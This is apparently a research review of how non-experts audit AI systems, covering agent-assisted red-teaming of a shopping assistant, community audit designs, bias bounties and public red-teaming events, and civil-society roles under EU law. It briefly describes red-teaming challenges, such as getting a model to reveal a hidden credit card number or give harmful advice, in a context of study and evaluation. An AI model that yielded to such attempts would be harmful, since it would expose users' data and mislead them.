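The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 attempts that students made with the agents. Students recorded the same type of failure as the Detector in 96% of those cases, and the same severity in 81%. They also submitted 150 of the agents' 160 draft reports unchanged. One student said that they had felt less connected to the reports when working with AI and had not spent much time thinking about them.

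Despite the 96% figure, students often did not agree with the Detector that the assistant had failed. The Detector flagged 275 attempts, but students counted only 51 in all as successful, so they must have left out at least 224 of the flagged ones. Some students complained that it reported harmless replies as failures. The matching labels are therefore better evidence that students left the agent's description in place than that they found it convincing.

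Auditors might leave a draft unedited because it is good or because they didn't check it. To find out whether they checked, researchers could put deliberate mistakes in some of the flags and reports, then count how many the auditors corrected.

The rise in successes is similarly hard to interpret, because students decided for themselves whether an attempt had succeeded, and with the agents they could see the Detector's assessment before finalising their report. Suppose 100 attempts without agents and 100 attempts with agents each produce ten real failures. Without the agents, students notice four. With the Detector's help, they notice all ten but also accept four false alarms. The recorded success rate rises from 4% to 14%, even though the attempts were no better at producing failures.

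In this example, the Detector reveals six real failures but also leads to four mistakes, a trade-off that may well be worthwhile. But someone who saw only the success rates would think there were ten new discoveries. Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved agents.

The same uncertainty affects the evidence that students learned from the suggestions. When agents were available, the messages that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% without them. Students may have picked up useful ideas, and some said they had. But the Detector also assessed these attempts, so it could have influenced what students counted as a success.

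Auditors who use these tools may succeed more often but judge less independently, and independence is one of the main reasons to involve many people. If 11 auditors each judge a reply correctly 70% of the time, and do so independently, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If all 11 copy a detector that is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, even though their unanimous verdict will look stronger than a split vote.

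The agents and the shopping assistant all ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 model, which adds to this risk. If the model tends to treat a misleading claim as harmless, the assistant may make the claim and the Detector may miss it. Using a different company's model for the Detector might help, although models trained on similar data can have similar weaknesses.

One simple remedy would be to hide the Detector's opinion until the auditor has recorded a verdict. The auditor could then change the verdict, and the software would keep both versions. This would take longer, but it would show what auditors noticed for themselves and what the Detector added.

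### What four professionals wanted to know

Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems for online retailers. Each spent about an hour trying the tool and examining the students' results on a dashboard. The dashboard showed unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones, so the professionals could judge whether ten failures came from 20 attempts or from 2,000.

They disagreed about which findings to deal with first. One considered severity before frequency, and another started with the most common type of failure. A third would have forwarded any privacy, fairness or policy problem, however rare. The order in which a company responds to users' findings may therefore depend on who receives them.

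The professionals wanted to repeat a successful test after the company had tried to fix the problem, which would require the exact messages and circumstances of the original test. They also wanted to know how up to date the agents were and why they had suggested particular tests. One said the job had changed from red-teaming to managing "the red teaming agents".

This creates a new task for experts. If the number of failures falls between two audits, the shopping assistant may have improved, or someone may have changed the Detector. To tell the difference, an auditor needs records of which version of each agent produced each result. A community group that used the tool would also need someone to keep those records.

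Four interviews cannot show what the whole industry wants. Three of the study's eight authors also worked for eBay, so the study reflects retailers' concerns better than shoppers'. Still, some interviewees worried that companies might first give auditors an AI assistant and later replace the auditors.

### Harms that a tool has no category for

The students in the shopping study chose what to test, but they had to describe each problem using eight types of failure that the researchers had defined. This is the basis of a wider objection that experts still decide what a tool can test, because they choose its categories before any non-expert uses it.

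For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four workshops with 22 public school educators on O'ahu, Hawaii. The state requires its public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and teachers there are adopting generative AI quickly. The educators discussed errors they had come across and designed their own auditing tools.

ChatGPT's answer to a question about Captain James Cook shows what a general-purpose tool might miss. The answer described Hawaiians welcoming Cook at first, tensions growing and his visit ending tragically with his death in 1779. It left out that Cook had tried to kidnap the island's ruling chief and that his crew had brought diseases that killed thousands of Hawaiians.

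Checking each sentence for accuracy would not reveal this problem, because the harm lies in what the answer omits and whose point of view it takes. The shopping study's categories would not fit it well either. They include invented facts and discrimination based on a user's characteristics, but not one-sided accounts of history. The study's tool was not meant for history lessons, and a teacher who adapted it would have to add new categories before the agents could look for this kind of harm.

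The educators wanted to see the sources of an answer, to know whether it reflected Western accounts or Native Hawaiian experience, and to flag problems. These ideas resemble existing features, but ordinary source-identification software links an answer to a document. The educators wanted to trace the genealogy of the knowledge itself, because genealogy is central to Hawaiian culture. A developer who had not spoken to them might have added only a list of links.

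Zhao and colleagues argue that auditing should be a community process rather than a task for isolated individuals. They want communities to help decide who takes part, what an audit is for and how the tool works. In IndieLabel, by contrast, each person audits from their own point of view. A community process could draw on elders or language teachers, whose knowledge no single user could replace. It could also silence members who disagree with the majority, a risk that IndieLabel's separate reports avoid.

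The workshops produced designs but no working tool, so they cannot show that a community's design would find more errors than a general one. The researchers also accept that the designs may not suit other places. But the objection does not depend on either point, because users will have difficulty reporting a harm if the form has no box for it.

Control of data was another concern. Under the principle of data sovereignty, Indigenous communities should own the data about them and decide how others use it. An audit can conflict with this principle. For example, a teacher may need to supply the correct version of a traditional story to show that a chatbot has mistranslated it. The company that makes the chatbot could then use that version to train its next model without giving the community anything in return.

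### Collecting real conversations with ChatGPT

Users who collect their own evidence don't have to start from an expert's list of possible failures. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension for reporting on everyday conversations with ChatGPT. The user describes the conversation, its purpose and how it went, rates it from 1 to 5, and adds a link that the software uses to retrieve the full text.

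In a two-week trial, 26 college students used ChatGPT as they normally would and submitted 206 reports, 194 of which the researchers could analyse. The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, but in 45 of the analysed conversations (23%) the student's rating or comments indicated a problem.

The most common of these failures was that ChatGPT misunderstood the request. A test for bias or dangerous content would miss most of them. In one case, a student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation a 4, but noted that about 10% of the information was inaccurate. An outsider who saw only the rating, or only the text, could easily have counted it as a success.

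Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those without. This does not show that asking more questions causes failure, because people often ask again when the first answer was poor, and some tasks, such as fixing computer code, both need more messages and fail more often.

Participants chose which conversations to report, and the researchers had asked for those worth reflecting on, so the 23% figure is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails students. Students also could not report errors they had not noticed, so more than seven of the conversations probably contained factual errors.

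MonitrLLM is meant for communities to run themselves. The code is open, and a group can put it on its own server and change the questions on the form. But in this trial the researchers wrote the questions and defined the types of failure. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest involving participants in these decisions next time. The trial shows that ordinary users will supply detailed evidence, but not yet that a community can run an audit without researchers.

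### Who controls each tool

Most of these tools let users choose individual tests, but the designers usually decide what kind of problem the tests can reveal.

| Tool | Who sets the question? | Who judges harm? | Who holds the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndieLabel | Users choose topics, but researchers chose to test for toxicity | Each user, with the help of predicted ratings | Reports from the public version go to the alliance's database |
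| Advertising tool | Users choose which characteristic to test | Users, after a language model has sorted the advertisements | The test data describes invented people |
| WeAudit | Users choose what to test in an image generator | Users, in discussion with others | Reports go to AI professionals |
| Human-Agent Audit Collaboration | Users choose targets from the researchers' categories, with suggestions from an agent | Users, after seeing an agent's assessment; company staff then set priorities | Reports go to company staff |
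| MonitrLLM | Researchers wrote the form in the trial, but a community could rewrite it | Users say what went wrong; researchers classified it in the trial | Whoever runs the server |
| Designs from Hawai'i | The community | The community | The community, if it follows the principle of data sovereignty |

The table has no column for the technical work, where independence from experts is hardest to achieve. Someone has to maintain the software, check the AI agents and adapt the tool when a platform changes. A community could hire a developer for this and still decide which questions to investigate, much as a civil rights group can hire a statistician. The community would need money and enough understanding of the tool to notice when the developer's choices affected the results.

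A community that holds the data also has less control over it than one that owns it. A school in Hawai'i could run MonitrLLM on its own server, write the questions in Hawaiian and decide who may read the reports, but OpenAI would still have the original conversations because they took place on ChatGPT.

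## What companies and public programmes do with non-expert findings

Reports from tools such as WeAudit go to professionals at AI companies, who decide whether to act on them. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 12 such professionals at nine technology companies. All 12 worked in the United States and had asked users to help test an AI product.

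Eleven of them also discussed two ways to organise an audit. In a "developer-led" audit, the company chooses the system, the testers and the method. In a "user-led" audit, users make these choices and the company sees only the results.

### How product teams recruit users

All 12 practitioners had trouble recruiting people with the right background, and half relied heavily on personal contacts or existing customers. One company wanted users from Japan and Korea to check its labels for a sea whose name the two countries dispute, but it had few Asian employees and struggled to find such users. Another team tried to list every relevant combination of identities but was overwhelmed by the number of categories.

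Companies often turn to crowdworkers because interviews and focus groups reach too few people. One team learned a lot from focus groups about its language software, but the software covered too many languages to hold focus groups for each one. The team instead paid Mechanical Turk workers to mark offensive sentences, and the workers found many that its model had missed.

Crowdwork is also easier to pay for, because workers receive a fee for each task they complete. All 12 practitioners paid their testers, but five did not know how they would pay users who explored a product freely and discussed it with one another. One team considered rewarding good feedback, then dropped the idea because it could not define "good". These difficulties push companies towards crowdwork, the kind of audit in which users have the least control.

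Recruiting many testers does not guarantee that the right people take part. If a group makes up 3% of users, a company recruiting at random would need 99 testers to have a 95% chance of including at least one member. A majority vote would then discard that person's report if the other 98 saw nothing wrong. One practitioner said that such outliers are often the testers a team should care about most. To keep their reports, someone has to read the testers' explanations as well as count the votes, which is slow when there are thousands of reports.

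### What stops companies acting on reports

Practitioners needed figures to persuade their managers. One practitioner could not say what percentage of users disliked a product's recommendations, and a product manager called the work "distracting and counterproductive". The same practitioner described a vicious circle in which data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before they would approve studies with marginalised communities, but little existed because nobody had treated those communities as users.

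Eight of the 12 said that companies prioritise some users' reports over others. One expected the business team to put a complaint from researchers at a major institute ahead of the same complaint from one community college user. Another said that business teams sometimes ignored reports from people outside the target market.

Six practitioners worried about publicity. One team had asked users to test its models, and some posted the worst outputs on social media instead of reporting them. A practitioner at another company said an audit report would be extremely useful "if it only goes to us".

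Users' reports could still help staff who already wanted a change. Five practitioners used quotations from users to convince colleagues that a problem was worth fixing. At one company, conversations with donors from marginalised communities led a team to rethink the data it used to predict who would give money.

Deng and colleagues did not count how many reports led to repairs. Their participants were unusually committed to fairness, so other companies probably do less with what users tell them. The study first appeared in 2022, before most companies had released a chatbot.

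### Three public programmes

Public programmes are easier to examine than private testing because their organisers publish the rules. The table compares Twitter's 2021 contest, a 2023 chatbot-testing event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and a 2024 pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| | Twitter | DEF CON | NIST pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could enter | Anyone with an account on the bug-reporting site HackerOne | People attending the conference | US residents aged 18 or over |
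| Pay | $7,000, shared by five winners | Prizes for top scorers | None reported |
| Who set the tasks | Twitter chose the algorithm, and entrants chose which harm to look for | The organisers | NIST |
| Who judged the findings | Twitter staff, then four judges, including Twitter's head of security | Graders for the organisers | Judges not named |
| What followed | No product changes planned | A public report and data for a later contest | A second event for top scorers |

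Twitter's contest was the first known "bias bounty", a programme that pays outsiders for finding bias, much as companies pay hackers for finding security flaws. It covered the image-cropping software that users had already criticised. *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) gave entrants a week to find harms that Twitter's own study had missed.

According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), Twitter received about 32 entries, and its staff had less than 48 hours to read and grade them. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, found that the software preferred young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Other entrants found that it rarely selected people with white hair and that it favoured English text over Arabic script in memes. These results went beyond the race and gender comparisons in Twitter's study.

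These bounty results are weaker evidence for non-expert auditors. Entrants had to submit code that reproduced the harm, and the named winners included a doctoral student in computer science and a machine-learning engineer. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reviews five such programmes. Most of the winners had quantitative backgrounds, even though four of the five programmes were open to the public.

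Twitter's scoring also gave more points to harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, told Tech Brew that this discouraged entrants from looking for harms to small groups such as trans people.

Twitter had partly retired the software three months before the contest. The company told ZDNet, in a statement reproduced in Hi-Network's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues*, that its goal "was not to identify additional changes we need to make to our product". It hoped to use the lessons elsewhere but held no more public bias bounties.

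The DEF CON event was much larger, with more than 2,000 people testing language models from several companies in 50-minute sessions. They chose from a list of challenges, such as making a model reveal a hidden credit card number. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) examines six red-teaming exercises, and AI companies conducted all but this one on their own models.

In 2024, Humane Intelligence, a non-profit involved in the event, based a contest with about $10,000 in prizes on data from the event. Beginners in the contest looked for gaps in a set of test prompts and wrote new prompts to fill them. The new prompts may improve later tests, but they are not evidence that a company repaired its model.

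In September and October 2024, 457 people joined the NIST pilot described in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice, a travel assistant to make mistakes and a film guide to reveal spoilers. The pilot was open to people without technical training, but NIST had chosen all three scenarios.

The organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers to test AI office software from four companies at a security conference. The testers also assessed whether NIST's own list of AI risks was useful for red-teaming. This gave them some influence over the risk categories as well as the tests, but only people who had done well in the contest could take part.

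Humane Intelligence ran a similar exercise with Singapore's government, covering nine countries and languages. The exercise provided data for new benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom worked for the organisers, consider these programmes a success but report no repairs to the models tested.

### A bounty that changes the model

A contest's rules could require entrants to fix the problems they find. Kucenko and colleagues describe a method by Ira Globus-Harris and others in which each entrant submits a definition of a group that the current model serves badly and a replacement model that does better for that group. The organiser checks the claim on data the entrant has not seen. If the improvement is real, the system uses the replacement for that group.

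Suppose a model makes mistakes for 10% of all users, but for 30% of a group that makes up a tenth of users. An entrant submits a model that makes mistakes for 20% of that group. Using the new model only for that group reduces the overall error rate from 10% to 9% and doesn't change anyone else's results.

The organisers give up some control by agreeing in advance what evidence will change the system. However, entrants must be able to build a model. The method also cannot detect problems caused by missing or unrepresentative data, because every replacement is judged against the data the organisers already have. In a trial with 83 students, teams that combined their own analysis with automated methods did better than those that relied on automation alone.

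### Audits that begin with an affected group

In a community-led audit, the people whom a system affects help to choose what to investigate. Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, in *Community-led AI Audits*, set out the method used by Eticas, a Spanish auditing organisation. It has nine steps:

1. Listen to communities and choose a system.
2. Study the system and people's experience of it.
3. Identify everyone involved, including those it affects indirectly.
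4. Check what data the auditors can legally obtain.
5. Form alliances with community organisations.
6. Agree on the questions, methods and timetable.
7. Collect the data.
8. Analyse it.
9. Recommend changes.

The community's role in an audit depends on the method. Members can design and run experiments, or donate records of their ordinary use. In Europe, they can also ask a company for the personal data it holds about them and give a copy to the auditors. When the auditors scrape data or read the code, members mostly advise and observe.

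Eticas used this approach to audit RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. It worked with Irídia, a group that defends prisoners' rights, which helped to develop the method, identified interviewees, gained their trust and took part in the interviews. Eticas also tested the system's predictions statistically, using substitute data because the authorities had published so little.

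The interviews revealed problems that the statistics could not. Prisoners were the least aware of the system, although it affected their lives. Prison workers who supplied its information did not know how it worked and did not feel able to contradict its estimates. Human checks on the software offer little protection if the people doing them are afraid to disagree.

Eticas published the audit in June 2024. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues report no change to RisCanvi as a result. They also credit Irídia, not the prisoners, with shaping the audit, so an advocacy group represented the people affected. That may be unavoidable in a prison, but prisoners might have asked different questions.

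In another audit, Eticas examined how facial analysis by the insurer Zurich affected people with Down's syndrome. The software estimates a customer's age, weight and smoking habits from their face to price life insurance. A local organisation, Cedown Jerez, recruited people willing to donate their data. Its main contribution was the trust it had built over years, which an outside auditor could not have gained quickly.

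### What makes owners abandon an algorithm

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns asking organisations to stop using a system, 24 of which had succeeded in at least one place. Large audits aimed at a specific problem were "highly effective". Many organisations, for example, cited Gender Shades, the expert-led audit of face classification, when they suspended the sale or use of facial recognition.

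This supports work on a scale that most users could not manage alone. But affected people have sometimes supplied the data that made such work possible. When Missouri planned to use an algorithm to allocate home care, legal aid groups and researchers asked home care nurses to complete its assessments, then used the results to estimate its effects on 1,200 patients. The researchers could not have done this alone because they lacked realistic data, and a single patient could not have seen the overall pattern.

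Some campaigns succeeded without a large audit. The US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after activists posted its harmful advice on social media. A single harmful answer was enough to show the danger. A senior employee had accused one of the activists of lying, then retracted the accusation.

Owners were also less likely to fix or abandon a system when they dealt with complaints in private. After Colin Madland's complaint about Zoom's virtual background went viral, Zoom invited him to a call. The call reassured Madland, but the public could not tell what Zoom had promised. This is a reason to be wary of programmes that let a company keep users' reports to itself.

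Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that governments and other organisations use to make decisions about people. People who use a chatbot know they are using it, but a family may not know that software has assessed it. Legal challenges to such assessment systems can be slow and expensive. One in Idaho, over cuts to home care, took 2,000 hours of lawyers' time and more than $40,000 in expert fees.

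The 40 cases cannot show how often audits succeed, because the researchers chose well-documented campaigns. An audit may also get credit for a decision that the owner made for commercial reasons. Abandoning an algorithm does not always end the harm either. Most owners did not reconsider past decisions, and the policing software PredPol remained on sale under a new name after Los Angeles police stopped using it.

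### Unpaid work

A company can get a lot of testing for little money. The prizes in Twitter's contest averaged about $219 per entry, and about 25 entrants received nothing. The users who had first exposed the cropping problem also received nothing, as the Algorithmic Justice League pointed out. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team behind the contest, acknowledged that companies were "essentially getting free labor" from users who found faults on their own.

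Security bounties have raised the same concern. According to SIWPS, a research institute at Columbia University, a study based on more than 40 interviews with bounty workers and security experts warned against relying on vulnerable workers to fix vulnerable systems.

The obvious remedy is to pay people for their time, whether or not they find anything. Deng and colleagues paid the practitioners they interviewed $35 an hour. If each Twitter entry took 20 hours, paying that rate would have cost the company $22,400, more than three times its prize fund. A large company can easily pay that, but it is a lot of money for a tenants' group.

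Another option is to pay some of the participants. In 2024 the US Department of Defense held a contest to find bias in a chatbot, with $24,000 in prizes and no need for coding experience. After the top three prizes, $8,000 remained, enough to pay $250 each to 32 people who passed the qualifying stage. Payment makes it easier to take part, but it does not remove the advantage of training, and a security professional won the contest.

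### Disturbing material

*Reality Check* (2025) lists exposure to toxic and violent content among the risks of red-teaming. Deng and colleagues compare testers with content moderators, who can suffer lasting psychological harm. The people an insult targets are often the best at recognising it, so recruiting them for their experience may also expose them to the most harm.

Kucenko and colleagues report that participants in a workshop on bias bounties from queer perspectives also warned that a programme that asks testers about their identity could reveal someone's sexuality without their consent.

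Humane Intelligence offered no beginners' level in a contest on detecting extremist propaganda, because the material was sensitive and it wanted more experienced entrants. This protected novices but also excluded people who might have recognised propaganda that the experts missed.

Organisers could instead warn testers about the content, limit how long they spend on it, let them stop without losing pay and provide counselling. This would probably reduce the harm, though none of these programmes has tested how well it works. For some systems, it may be better to have trained staff collect the worst material and ask affected people only about the cases the staff cannot judge.

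### Consultation without power

A company may consult users mainly to improve its image. One practitioner interviewed by Deng and colleagues warned of "ethics-washing" if companies collected reports from marginalised users and then ignored them. The researcher Paola Lopez similarly argued that Twitter's contest let the company claim transparency without giving outsiders real insight into how the software worked.

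Developer-led audits also offer little opportunity to reject a product altogether. Another practitioner pointed out that these audits are designed to find faults in a product, whereas users may think the product should not exist. The queer workshop's organisers concluded that bounties cannot be effective unless communities own them.

Twitter's programme found real faults, so that conclusion is too strong if it means that company programmes never do. It is more convincing about what happens after faults are found, since Twitter alone decided what to do with the results. Shared control would require commitments before the audit begins. Tech Monitor's *Could bias bounty competitions tackle AI discrimination* quotes an expert who wants organisers to state what they can change and how soon.

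Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from computer security, under which a company has a set time to fix a fault before the person who found it may publish. This meets the company's reasonable wish for time to respond without letting it bury the report. Twitter's contest allowed entrants to publish after a delay but set no deadline for a repair.

### Reports that are too weak to act on

Companies also have legitimate reasons for ignoring some reports. Practitioners told Deng and colleagues that users sometimes misunderstood the task or left out the details needed to investigate. Large prizes can make this worse by attracting people who submit many careless claims.

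Twitter avoided vague reports by requiring code, which excluded people who could not write it. A company could instead teach users what to look for, but six of the 12 practitioners feared that too much guidance would lead users to repeat the company's own assumptions.

Expert verification avoids both problems if it comes after a user's report. The user could describe the harm in ordinary language, and a specialist could then reproduce it and measure how often it occurs. Specialists should record why they reject a report, and someone from the affected group should be able to challenge that decision. Otherwise, experts could again dismiss harms they do not recognise.

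Acting on non-expert findings takes staff as well as goodwill. The Algorithmic Justice League argues that organisations need "digestive systems" to assess, rank and act on reports. A company that opens a public contest without such a system will collect more complaints than it can handle.

### Civil society in EU audits

Legislation could give outside groups a role that does not depend on a company's invitation. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira et al., 2024) examines two EU laws. The AI Act requires an assessment of high-risk systems before they go on sale, but this assessment can be internal. The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms. Hartmann and colleagues consider these checks insufficient, partly because auditors who depend on a company for work may try to please it.

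One proposal would change the AI Act to allow third-party audits by researchers and civil society, with access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems. Another would change the Digital Services Act to give campaign groups and investigative journalists access to platforms' data.

Neither proposal has made much progress. The AI Act became law in 2024 without the proposed access, and the Digital Services Act still reserves restricted data for applicants from research institutions.

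The lack of this right matters most for systems that people cannot test themselves. With access to RisCanvi's real predictions, Eticas would not have needed substitute data to check them. With the right, Irídia could have asked for the records itself, although it would probably still have needed an auditor to analyse them.
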